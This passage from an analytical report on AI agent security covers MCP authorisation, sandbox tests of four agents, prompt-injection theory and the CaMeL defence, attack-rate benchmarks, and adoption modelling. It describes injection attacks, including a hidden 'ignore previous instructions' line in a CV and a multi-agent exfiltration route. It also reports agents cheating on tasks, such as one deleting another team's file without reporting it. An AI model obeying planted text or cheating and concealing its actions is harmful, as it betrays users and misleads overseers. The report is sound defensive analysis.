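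Bucknall and colleagues write that many server developers lacked the expertise to implement dynamic registration correctly. In November 2025, eight months after adding dynamic registration, Model Context Protocol (2025) made another method the preferred choice for programs and servers with no existing relationship. Under the new method, a program identifies itself by a web address where its maker publishes the program's name and the addresses that may receive its login codes. The server fetches that page and checks the request against it, so an attacker can't easily pose as another company's program without controlling that company's website.

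Dynamic registration remained as a fallback so that older software would keep working. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) deprecated it on 28 July 2026, meaning that new software should not adopt it. The same revision introduced a minimum of twelve months between deprecation and removal. The earliest that dynamic registration can be removed is therefore late July 2027, 28 months after it was introduced and 20 months after its replacement was.

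Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) also still makes authorisation as a whole "OPTIONAL", 16 months after the protocol added it. A server that anyone can use without logging in therefore complies with the standard. Some servers have good reason not to require a login, such as one that only looks up public weather data.

Authorisation also can't show whether the server itself is trustworthy. Bucknall and colleagues describe an unofficial server for the email service Postmark that behaved normally for 15 versions before it began secretly copying users' emails to an outsider. MCP's official directory of servers does not yet scan their code, a feature deferred to a later version.

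### Who should make local servers safe?

An agent's software starts a local server by reading a command from a configuration file and passing it to the operating system. OX Security, which sells software security products, pointed out that the official MCP kits don't check this command. Anyone who can change the configuration can therefore run any program on the computer. Every product built on the kits inherits this behaviour.

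OX Security wrote to Anthropic on 7 January 2026 and published its findings in April. According to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post critical of Anthropic, OX reported 7,374 vulnerable servers open to the internet. Anthropic replied that the design "does represent a secure default". Tom's Hardware reports that the company called the behaviour "expected" and declined to change the protocol.

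Anthropic argues that MCP assumes a trusted configuration, so developers must keep outsiders from altering it. The makers of LangChain and FastMCP, two popular kits for building agents and servers, took much the same view. The argument has some merit, because a program that starts other programs has to run the commands it receives. The security flaw arises when a developer lets strangers supply the command, for example through a web form.

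But if OX Security's count is right, many developers do let strangers supply it. As in the Capital One breach, those who built on the platform made the mistake, but a safer platform design would have limited the harm.

One proposed fix was for agents to start only servers whose publishers had supplied a verified description. According to Bucknall and colleagues, this would have stopped every existing local server from starting until its publisher supplied one. They expect such a change to become harder to make as more people use MCP. Anthropic instead clarified in MCP's security policy that the developer is responsible.

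### Four agents against an operating system's protections

Pirch and colleagues checked four free AI agents for nine protections found in an ordinary operating system. The agents were OpenClaw, a general-purpose assistant first released in November 2025, and three alternatives: IronClaw, designed primarily for security; Nanobot, designed to have little code; and NemoClaw, Nvidia's protective wrapper around OpenClaw. Each had only some of the protections, and none had process isolation, which stops one program from accessing another's working data.

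An agent without process isolation combines the results from all its tools into one text for the model to read. Words planted in an email can therefore influence what the agent does next with a spreadsheet. Android's sandbox prevents similar interference between apps.

The researchers also tried 16 attacks, some using messages from a person allowed to contact the agent and others using a malicious add-on. Each agent ran in a virtual machine that the researchers reset before every test. A monitor in the operating system recorded whether the attack reached its goal. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three tries. The totals below leave out attacks that didn't apply to an agent.

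| Agent | Sandbox | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Off by default | 16 of 16 |
| IronClaw | Covers some tools | 7 of 12 |
| Nanobot | Off by default, but on for the tests | 7 of 15 |
| NemoClaw | Covers the whole agent | 11 of 16 |

Wrapping an existing agent in a sandbox is a quick way to add security, but it can't fix the agent's design. NemoClaw had the most complete sandbox, which stopped four of the five attacks on the surrounding computer, but it did worse than IronClaw and Nanobot. It still runs OpenClaw inside the sandbox, with nothing to separate one user or add-on from another, and all five attacks targeting that weakness succeeded.

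Nanobot's result makes it look somewhat more secure than it is by default, because the researchers turned on its sandbox. Users have to enable the sandbox themselves because it works only on Linux. With it on, all five attacks on the computer failed.

Every agent let an attacker read another user's data and send messages to people the agent was not supposed to contact. Most of the attacks also worked on IronClaw with two other models, so switching models would probably not have helped much.

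These results don't extend to programming agents or commercially hosted ones, which Pirch and colleagues left out because their makers control them more tightly. Of the four agents, OpenClaw matters most because it is by far the most popular, with about 366,000 GitHub stars in May 2026, five times as many as the other three together. A star is only a bookmark, but if use is even roughly similar, most people who run one of these agents run OpenClaw, which failed every test.

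### How much use do the controls cover?

The best measurement of coverage is for authentication on remote MCP servers, by Zhou and colleagues.

| How the server checks who is connecting | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| A fixed key or token | 2,312 | 29.00% |

About 59% of the servers therefore had some authentication, but fewer than a third used OAuth, the method in MCP's specification. The protected share of actual use is probably higher than 59%, because most of the open servers the researchers checked at random were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. However, one open server exposed more than 5,000 of a company's internal records, including customers' names, phone numbers and home or office addresses.

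Nobody seems to have made a comparable count for sandboxes, gateways, filters or agent identities, and surveys of companies are a poor substitute. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) states that only 29% of companies considered themselves fully equipped against AI threats. Cisco, which sells AI security, asked about AI in general and relied on the companies' own judgement.

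Zhang and Colby (2026), in *The New Security Agenda*, surveyed 100 security chiefs at companies with more than 1,000 employees for the investment firm a16z. The seven most common priorities for 2027 all involve AI, and 87% of respondents expect higher security spending. But those priorities include using AI to defend ordinary systems, and companies that plan to buy protection may not have it yet.

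Experts also think some controls need more development. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders from industry, government and other fields to rank what AI security most needs. The leaders ranked better frameworks for agents' permissions third in importance. The report discloses that some of its contributors work for companies that would profit from its recommendations.

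### Agents on the three markers

The table uses 2026 as the earliest year in which half of organisations could have been running agents. If the actual year is later, the controls were available even earlier relative to it.

| Control and marker | Date reached | Lag from MCP's release (2024) | Lag from use by half of organisations (2026 or later) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters and logs: control available | 2023 | 1 year early | At least 3 years early |
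| Permission prompts, sandboxes, gateways and agent identity: control available | 2025 | 1 year | At least 1 year early |
| Permission prompts and sandboxes: safe by default | 2025 in some products, not yet in others | 1 year to over 2 years | Not yet known |
| MCP authorisation: control available | 2025 | 1 year | At least 1 year early |
| MCP authorisation: safe by default | Not by 2026 | Over 2 years | Not yet known |
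| Authentication on MCP servers: majority coverage | 2026, if flawed versions count | 2 years | 0 years or early |
| Other controls: majority coverage | No count exists | Not known | Not known |

By the first marker, agents are ahead of most earlier platforms, where the median control became available 3 to 6.5 years after launch. But that marker requires a working control, and a filter that works against crude attacks can fail against skilled ones. The date a filter meets the marker therefore depends on how much protection a buyer expects. Whether anything can stop prompt injection completely is a separate question.

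Sandbox defaults vary by product. Codex had its sandbox on by default by late 2025. Claude Code's was optional when Anthropic introduced it in October 2025, and OpenClaw's was still off by default in 2026. Controls on earlier platforms took a median of 7 to 9 years to become safe by default, so these missing defaults don't yet show that agents are taking longer.

Majority coverage is the hardest marker to judge because the answer depends on whether flawed authentication counts. More than half of known remote MCP servers require some form of authentication, which is enough if it does. But every server that Zhou and colleagues could fully test had a flaw in its authentication, so there is no evidence that most servers have sound authentication.

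## Can the main weaknesses of AI agents be fixed at the root?

The flaws in MCP's authentication have known repairs, so developers need only the time and a reason to make them. The idea of a security lag only makes sense if a sound fix exists and needs time to reach users. That was true for most of the older controls. Programmers could use parameterised queries a year before anyone publicly described SQL injection. The internet's shared protocols also had secure versions, as Bucknall and colleagues note, though they spread slowly. Prompt injection, the best-known weakness of AI agents, may have no such fix.

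### Why a language model can't separate data from instructions

Simon Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection because in both cases a program joins trusted instructions and untrusted text into one string. David C of the NCSC argues that the comparison is dangerous because it leads experienced web developers to expect that prompt injection can be fixed as completely as SQL injection.

His example is a recruitment system that uses a language model to score CVs against the job's requirements. In a sentence hidden in the CV, one applicant tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. If the model complies, the applicant's data has become an instruction, much as `anna' --` became part of a database command.

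Parameterised queries rule out SQL injection because the database never runs text marked as a value. Hardware can enforce a similar separation. David C mentions ARM processors that tag memory with its purpose and block other uses.

A language model has no equivalent, because it receives the recruiter's request and the CV as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and repeatedly predicts the next token. Developers can make an attack less likely to work by labelling the CV as data or training the model to favour the recruiter's request, but the model still receives both in the same sequence. Blocking known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" does little, because an attacker can reword them endlessly. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be.

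David C suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when an attacker tricks it into using privileges the attacker lacks. For instance, a job applicant can't send email from the employer's account, but might get the recruitment system to do so. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C thinks they can't fully repair a language model and should therefore limit the harm it can do when an attacker confuses it.

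Among other rules, he recommends that a model reading somebody's text should have only that person's privileges. A system that reads CVs could then do only what an applicant could. He writes that if an organisation can't accept the remaining risk, the task may not suit a language model.

This argument explains why nobody has found a complete fix, but it doesn't prove that none is possible. David C claims only "a good chance" that none will come. Image recognition offers some support for his pessimism. Researchers have known for over a decade that small changes to a picture can fool image recognition systems, and Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) note in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that the problem is still open.

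### How CaMeL protects a vulnerable model

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think that careful design of the system around a language model may keep an agent secure even if the model itself stays vulnerable. David C also wants ordinary software to constrain what the model can do, so the two sides disagree less about what to build than about whether the result would count as a fix.

The best-known attempt is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works. Suppose a user asks an agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting. CaMeL turns the request into a short program, roughly like this:

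```
email = get_last_email()
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find Bob's address", email)
send_email(to=address, body="Our meeting is tomorrow")
```

1. A planning model writes the program. It sees the user's request but never the email, so nothing in the email can affect the plan.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software with no AI in it, runs the first line. It fetches the email and labels it as untrusted.
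3. The interpreter gives the email to a second, quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return text. The planning model doesn't see the answer.
4. The interpreter labels the address as untrusted too, because it came from the email.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks its rules. If they allow email only to trusted recipients and Bob's address isn't on the list, it asks the user to approve the message.

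If the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox, the instruction has no effect, because no line of the program forwards anything. But an attacker can still trick the quarantined model into returning the attacker's address instead of Bob's. Willison missed this route when he proposed using two separate models in 2023. CaMeL's labels and rules can block it if someone has written the right rule.

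That condition worries Willison, although he calls CaMeL the first credible defence he has seen that doesn't rely on more AI. Users have to write rules and keep them up to date, and those who get too many approval requests start saying yes to everything. He admits that after two decades in application security he still hasn't fully worked out Amazon's permission system. Cloud customers have often set such permissions too broadly, so CaMeL could replace some prompt injection with misconfiguration.

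### What CaMeL achieves and what it costs

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on multi-agent systems, in which one agent divides up a task and passes the parts to specialists. They ran 949 attack cases on each of five models. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded. Multi-CaMeL is their extension of CaMeL.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
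|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Two older models account for nearly all of the average in the first column. A low rate doesn't always mean a model is secure. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite finished only 28% of the harmless tasks, so it probably failed to carry out many of the attackers' instructions as well. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks than those in the benchmark might succeed against GPT-5.5, despite its rate of zero.

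The few attacks that got past CaMeL all exploited the handover between agents. In one demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the applicant database. The agent that read the database and the coordinating agent both treated the planted text as untrusted. But the coordinating agent then included the summary in its request to a third agent, which sends messages. The third agent treated the whole request as trusted and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

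Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this gap exists in any system with more than one agent and at least one tool that returns untrusted data. For some request, that data can change the system's plan, even if every agent uses CaMeL. The proof assumes that agents can pass one tool's result to another tool, as most useful agents can.

Multi-CaMeL closes the gap by splitting each request between agents into two parts. The message must come from trusted sources. Any tool output is passed separately as a named variable, which the receiving agent's planning model can't read. This resembles a parameterised query, which keeps a fixed command separate from the values that fill its placeholders.

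The protection makes agents less useful. On a separate set of 112 workplace tasks, CaMeL lowered the share that agents completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for those two. This is partly because the planning model has to write the whole program before it receives any data. It also needs the format of each tool's output in advance, so the researchers had to add that information to every tool's description.

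The drawbacks may be greater in everyday use than these results suggest, because the tests ran without any rules on where data may go. Peters-Gill and colleagues left such rules out because any particular set would have been arbitrary. A company that adds them would also face blocked actions and requests for approval. But the drawbacks seem to shrink as models improve.

### Six ways to restrict an agent

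CaMeL is one of several designs based on the principle that untrusted text must not be able to trigger any harmful action once an agent has read it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six such designs.

| Design | How it restricts the agent | What an attacker's text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing, if it arrives in those results |
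| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads untrusted data | Change the content of an action, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns only a simple answer, such as yes or no | Make that one answer wrong |
| Dual model | A model without tools reads untrusted text, and the planning model handles the results without seeing them | Corrupt those results |
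| Code, then execute | The model writes a program before any untrusted data arrives, as in CaMeL | Corrupt the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Affect the search for information, but not the wording of the reply |

In the map-reduce design, for example, an agent that collects a month's invoices would give each file to a separate model and ask only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file could at most be wrongly counted as an invoice, and an attacker could achieve as much by sending a real one.

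Action selection suits a customer service chatbot that only looks up orders or links to settings pages. None of the six suits an assistant that should read any message and do whatever seems sensible, because the untrusted text is supposed to influence what it does. SQL has a smaller version of this problem because placeholders don't work for column names, so sites have to check those names against a permitted list. An assistant with open-ended tasks would need a list of everything it might reasonably do.

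Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this limit and think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while both the agents and their defences depend on current language models. Narrow agents therefore have a sound control that could spread over the years, as earlier controls did, but no one can yet say when a complete fix for general-purpose agents might arrive.

### How often do attacks succeed now?

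Most companies run general-purpose models without a design like CaMeL, so their security depends heavily on how well the models themselves resist prompt injection. Anthropic publishes some of the most detailed figures on this in the reports it releases with each model. The table combines several of these with figures from benchmarks by the security company Gray Swan. The sources are The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and its later article on Opus 5, VentureBeat on Opus 4.6, and *Section 8*, an online summary of Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview.

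| Test | Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, very strong attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% on the first try, 33.6% within 10 tries, 63% within 100 |
| Gray Swan, indirect prompt injection | Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% within 15 tries |
| Gray Swan, indirect prompt injection | Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% within 15 tries |
| Operating a computer's screen | Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% on the first try |
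| Operating a computer's screen | Claude Mythos Preview | 0.43% on the first try |
| Web browsing | Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.4% of test environments |
| Web browsing | Claude Mythos Preview | 1 of 148 test environments |
| Web browsing | Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 129 test scenarios |

Only rows with the same test can be compared directly, and the web browsing tests may have changed before Opus 5. Even so, results improved a lot between Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and Opus 5, released that July.

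The number of tries an attacker gets matters as much as the model. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on a single try and 63% of the time within 100 tries. If every try had an independent 4.7% chance, the second figure would be above 99%, so some of the attackers' goals must be much harder to reach than others. A company that sees only the 4.7% would badly underestimate a patient attacker. When Opus 4.6 operated a computer's screen, 78.6% of attacks succeeded within 200 tries, and 57.1% did with Anthropic's extra safeguards switched on. In a restricted programming environment, no attack on the same model succeeded within 200 tries, even without the extra safeguards.

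Even if no attack succeeds in 129 scenarios, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Real attackers also don't choose their methods at random from a benchmark, so their success rate could be higher.

OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol was 97.13% robust to instructions hidden in outside content, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). If that is the share of attacks it withstood, about one in 35 succeeded. The figure was 99.99% for direct attempts to override its instructions. The lower figure matters more for agents that read email and web pages.

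The largest recent independent test is a public contest in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which ran from 16 to 27 November 2026. More than 4,500 people made 5.7 million attempts to break the safeguards of 26 models, and 2.8% succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. About a quarter of the participants broke at least one model. Gray Swan uses its contests to collect both prompt injections and jailbreaks, in which users talk a model out of its own rules, so these rates don't measure prompt injection alone.

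Determined testers have defeated many published defences. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite large-scale tests that found successful attacks on every leading model they covered. OpenAI has acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

Whether a rate of 1% or 2% is good enough depends on what it is compared with. Willison calls 99% "a failing grade" in application security, because attackers look for the remaining 1%, and a site that blocked only 99% of SQL injections would soon be breached. But the alternative to an agent is often an employee, and employees fall for fraudulent emails too. Willison mentions a well-known security researcher who did so while jet-lagged. The standard for SQL injection is right for an agent that can move money without anyone's approval, but it seems too strict for one that only sorts a newsletter folder.

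### Failures without an attacker

Agents also do harm when nobody is attacking them. Gray Swan measures how often they cheat, either by taking a shortcut that satisfies a task's scoring without doing the job properly or by crossing a line they shouldn't. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, which has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent has to free up space in storage shared by several teams. One agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

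Gray Swan published rates for 20 models in December 2026. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives the highest and lowest rates and the models they belong to.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
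| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These rates are averages over Gray Swan's own scenarios, and agents doing a company's ordinary work may cheat more or less often. But the highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest on the same test, so developers evidently have a lot of influence over how often their agents cheat.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found cheating in all five models it checked, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The institute counted an agent as cheating if the agent left the permitted scope of a cybersecurity test or broke an explicit rule. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. The institute treats its figures as minimums because a second AI system searched the records for violations and may have missed some. When the researchers asked the models about the cheating afterwards, the models called it wrong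 less than half the time.

Defences against prompt injection don't address this. CaMeL keeps an outsider's text from changing the plan, but it trusts the planning model, and a model that cheats can write a bad plan without outside help. Older security controls are more useful here. The agent that deleted the shared file couldn't have done so if its account had been limited to its own team's files.

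The cause is different too. Developers train agents partly by rewarding good results, and an agent can learn to earn the reward without doing the work. According to InternetUA, Anthropic found in August 2026 that models which had learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour. The low rates of cheating for some models suggest that better training can reduce it, but no developer has shown how to rule it out.

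### One update for everyone

Providers of AI models usually run them on their own computers, so unlike most makers of older software, they can improve a model for all of its users at once, as Amazon did with its activity log. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes it as an upgrade to Opus 4.8. The upgrade cut successful attacks within 15 tries by nearly two-thirds on Gray Swan's benchmark. Companies that switched benefited without rewriting their own software, whereas the developers of a website with 50 unsafe database queries have to fix each one.

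The advantage doesn't extend to models that people download and run themselves, because the developer can't replace those copies. Downloadable models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst in Gray Swan's cheating test. Customers of hosted models may also stay on an old version because their other software depends on its behaviour.

An update can also make some things worse. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark, but on safety tests for programming and computer use it scored between two earlier models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released that September, calls the results of its standard safety tests "mixed" compared with Mythos 5.

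A programmer who repairs a database query can read the new code and see that the flaw is gone, but nobody can yet read a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, and confirm that a given attack will fail. Developers have to try attacks and count how many work, and repeat this for every new version. If an agent passes a company's tests, the company can't assume that it will still pass after an update, even if the provider's overall figures have improved.

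## What does faster deployment do to the lag?

Developers seem to be connecting agents to other software much faster than people took up earlier platforms. If security tooling takes as long to catch up as it did then, far more use will go unprotected in the meantime. How much more depends on how fast adoption really is and whether security tooling is also developing faster.

### MCP servers and internet hosts

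Bucknall and colleagues report over 70,000 potential MCP servers about 15 months after the protocol's release, and say the internet took about two decades to reach as many hosts (connected computers). The growth tables in Zakon's *Hobbes' Internet Timeline* (1997) support this, listing 4 hosts in 1969, 56,000 in October 1988 and 80,000 in January 1989. On these counts, MCP reached that size about 15 times as fast as the internet did.

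But many of the "potential" servers were not usable. The count comes from Stein (2026), *How are AI agents used?*, which found 73,338 candidates on GitHub and in a registry of MCP servers. Removing duplicates, projects that nobody had starred, and entries that were not servers or did not describe their tools left 19,388. *MCP-Eco* (2026) cites other studies with counts from about 1,900 to about 14,000.

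Using Stein's smaller figure hardly changes the comparison, because the internet passed 19,388 hosts in 1987, only a year or so before it passed 70,000. The starting date matters much more. TCP/IP, the internet's counterpart to MCP, became the network's only protocol on 1 January 1983, and the internet took about six years from then to reach 70,000 hosts.

A host was also a whole computer, often shared by many people, while an MCP server is a small program that AI can help write. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6% of new servers in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026. Websites and phone apps are closer comparisons. The website counts below come from Zakon, and the number of apps comes from Apple (2009).

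| What is counted | Counted from | Number reached | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet hosts | First hosts, 1969 | About 70,000 | 19 years |
| Internet hosts | Switch to TCP/IP, 1983 | About 70,000 | 6 years |
| Websites | Web's public opening, August 1991 | 23,500 | Under 4 years |
| Websites | Web's public opening, August 1991 | 100,000 | Under 4.5 years |
| iPhone apps | App Store's opening, July 2008 | Over 85,000 | Under 15 months |
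| Potential MCP servers | MCP's release, November 2024 | 73,338 | 15 months |
| Verified MCP servers | MCP's release, November 2024 | 19,388 | 15 months |

MCP servers multiplied faster than websites, but no faster than iPhone apps. Apple reviewed apps from the day the App Store opened, whereas MCP's official directory doesn't yet scan servers' code. A platform can therefore grow quickly without being left exposed if security controls are in place before the growth begins.

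None of these counts measures use. Stein found download figures for only 3,854 of the verified servers, and somebody can download and install a server that no agent ever calls.

### Generative AI, the PC and the internet

Surveys of people suggest a smaller difference in adoption speed than counts of servers do. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) found in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* that Americans adopted generative AI faster than they had adopted PCs or the internet, counting from each technology's first mass-market product. At work, however, it spread only about as fast as the PC.

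According to the St. Louis Fed's *Generative AI, Productivity and the Future of Work*, nearly 40% of American adults under 65 used generative AI less than two years after its introduction, compared with 20% for PCs after three years. Anthropic (2025) estimates that the internet took about five years to reach the adoption level AI reached in two.

The speed varies by country and education. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) finds that Korean workers use generative AI at about twice the American rate, and that it initially spread much faster in Korea than the internet did. In the EU in 2025, 49.0% of people with high education used generative AI, compared with 22.3% of those with low education, according to *Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's* (2026).

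How fast adoption looks also depends on the starting date. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025) points out that a quarter of workers used computers in 1984, fourteen years after Intel's microprocessor. But 1984 was only three years after the first mass-market PC, which Anthropic dates to 1981. Generative AI adoption looks fast partly because researchers count from ChatGPT's release in November 2022, although language models had existed for years.

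People can also have used a technology without depending on it. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) calls adoption "widespread but shallow". In fewer than 3% of job tasks, more than half of the workers who perform the task use AI. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026) reports that only about a quarter of users use AI every day.

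Most of this use involves chatbots, which carry less risk than an agent that can pay invoices. No comparable data series exists for agents, and fewer than half of organisations may be running them. But agents could spread faster than chatbots did, because providers can add them to products that people already have.

### A model with two curves

A simple model shows what faster adoption would do. Suppose adoption follows an S-curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again as few people remain to join. Let *T* be the number of years it takes to go from 10% to 90% of all potential use. Coverage by a security control follows the same curve *L* years later. If *t* is the number of years since adoption reached half, then

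adoption: *A*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*kt*)), with *k* = 4 ln 3 / *T*

unprotected share: *U*(*t*) = *A*(*t*) − *A*(*t* − *L*)

The value of *k* comes from the odds, the ratio of use already on the platform to use that isn't. The odds rise from 1/9 to 9 between 10% and 90%, a factor of 81, or 3^4. They grow by a factor of e^(*kT*) in *T* years on this curve, so *kT* = 4 ln 3.

The unprotected share peaks midway between the date when adoption reaches half and the date when coverage does. At that point it is

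peak unprotected share = tanh(ln 3 × *L*/*T*)

The peak share of potential use that is unprotected depends only on the ratio of *L* to *T*. It follows the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, so it rises from 0 and levels off toward 1 as the ratio grows. When *L* and *T* are equal, coverage reaches 10% just as adoption reaches 90%, so 80% of potential use is unprotected.

| Lag *L* | Time *T* from 10% to 90% adoption | Peak unprotected share | Adoption when coverage reaches 10% | Time with over half of potential use unprotected |
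|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 20 years | 50% | 50% | None |
| 10 years | 10 years | 80% | 90% | 9.8 years |
| 10 years | 3 years | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 10 years |
| 3 years | 3 years | 80% | 90% | 2.9 years |
| 1.5 years | 3 years | 50% | 50% | None |

In this model, the lag *L* is the time from half adoption to half coverage. It was 10 to 25 years for the web's two controls, while some phone controls reached half coverage before phones reached half adoption. If adoption takes three years instead of 20, the lag has to fall from 10 years to 18 months just to keep the peak gap between adoption and coverage at 50%.

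The total amount of unprotected use doesn't depend on *T*. Each percentage point of adoption goes unprotected for *L* years, whether adoption is fast or slow, so the total is *L* times the final level of adoption. If everyone eventually joins the platform and *L* is 10, the total equals 10 years of unprotected use by the whole world.

Fast adoption concentrates that total in a shorter period and means more retrofitting. With *L* at 10 and *T* at 20, half of all potential use is still to come when coverage reaches 10%, so a safe default could protect many newcomers from the start. With *T* at 3, almost everyone has already adopted the platform by that point.

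### How large is *T*?

Past values of *T* vary widely. Eurostat's 2014 and 2018 figures for large European firms imply about 20 years for the cloud. Surveys by the Cloud Native Computing Foundation imply about five years for containers, though the respondents were unusually keen on containers.

Generative AI use among American adults rose from 44.6% in the third quarter of 2024 to 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026 (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*). An S-curve through those two points gives a *T* of about 11 years if everyone eventually uses it, but only about five years if use levels off at 70%.

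The 11-year curve also doesn't fit the early history, since it puts 10% adoption in 2019, about three years before ChatGPT. Americans evidently took up chatbots very quickly at first and then more slowly.

If *L* is 10 years, the peak unprotected share would be 76% for the longer *T* and 97% for the shorter one. Cutting *L* to three years would lower the 76% to 29%. A shorter lag would clearly help a great deal, even if *T* is not known precisely.

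### What the model leaves out

The model treats harm as proportional to unprotected use, but attackers need time to learn a new system. Clark and colleagues found that a median of 110 days passed before the first exploitable flaw in a new software release became public. When adoption is fastest, use grows by about 11 percentage points in 110 days if *T* is 3 years, but by less than 2 if *T* is 20 years. If attackers learn at the same pace as before, faster deployment means more people will be using the platform when attacks first succeed. A large unprotected group may also attract attackers sooner.

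Security coverage may never catch up with use. If it stops at 80%, the remaining fifth stays exposed for as long as people use the platform, so total exposure has no upper limit. DNSSEC is a more extreme case, because it protects only about 1% of lookups. General-purpose agents would also stay exposed to prompt injection if nobody finds a complete fix.

Security tools may not spread at the same pace as the platform they protect. Amazon's basic activity log reached every cloud customer at once, while its safer metadata service spread over years. A serious breach may also slow adoption by persuading companies to wait.

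Finally, the model treats all use as equally dangerous. By Stein's estimate, tools that change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending an email, rose from 27% of tool use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. The same amount of unprotected use is therefore probably riskier than it was.

### Reasons to expect a shorter lag

AI may help defenders as much as it helps people adopt the platform. The security writer Bruce Schneier argues in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (Schneier on Security, April 2026) that tools for finding flaws are "even more valuable for defense". An attacker can use a flaw only until someone patches it, and the patch is permanent. Developers could also search new software for flaws before releasing it.

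*Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, an earlier essay by Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron on Schneier on Security, describes how this could develop. AI would first help expert researchers find flaws, and then companies would build the search into their normal operations. Later, developers would use AI to find and repair flaws before release. Finally, organisations would patch the software they bought without waiting for its maker. The three writers call all of this speculation.

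Using AI for some security work was already practical in 2025. In a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, AI systems from seven teams found 54 new vulnerabilities in four hours of computing time.

People securing agents have other advantages. Most of the security chiefs surveyed by Zhang and Colby expect larger budgets. Guidance on the risks of agents also appeared much sooner than it did for websites. Many companies already have central logins, activity logs and security staff, which they lacked when they first put up a website.

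Control over MCP is concentrated too. According to Bucknall and colleagues, two lead maintainers have the final say over the protocol, and they could push through a security feature that an open standards body might debate for years. They could also reject one that didn't suit their employers.

Most of these advantages help people build controls sooner. But most kinds of control for agents were already on sale within about a year of MCP's release. On earlier platforms, the long waits came after a control was available, while customers decided whether to install it or turn it on.

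### Are organisations fixing flaws faster?

The best recent evidence on that later step suggests the opposite. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point* compares Verizon's 2026 report with the previous year's, including how organisations handled the flaws that CISA lists as known to be exploited.

| Measure | Previous year's figure | 2026 report |
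|---|---|---|
| Breaches that began with an exploited flaw | 20% | 31% |
| Median time to patch a flaw fully | 32 days | 43 days |
| Listed flaws that organisations fixed completely | 38% | 26% |
| Listed flaws the median organisation had to fix | 11 | 16 |

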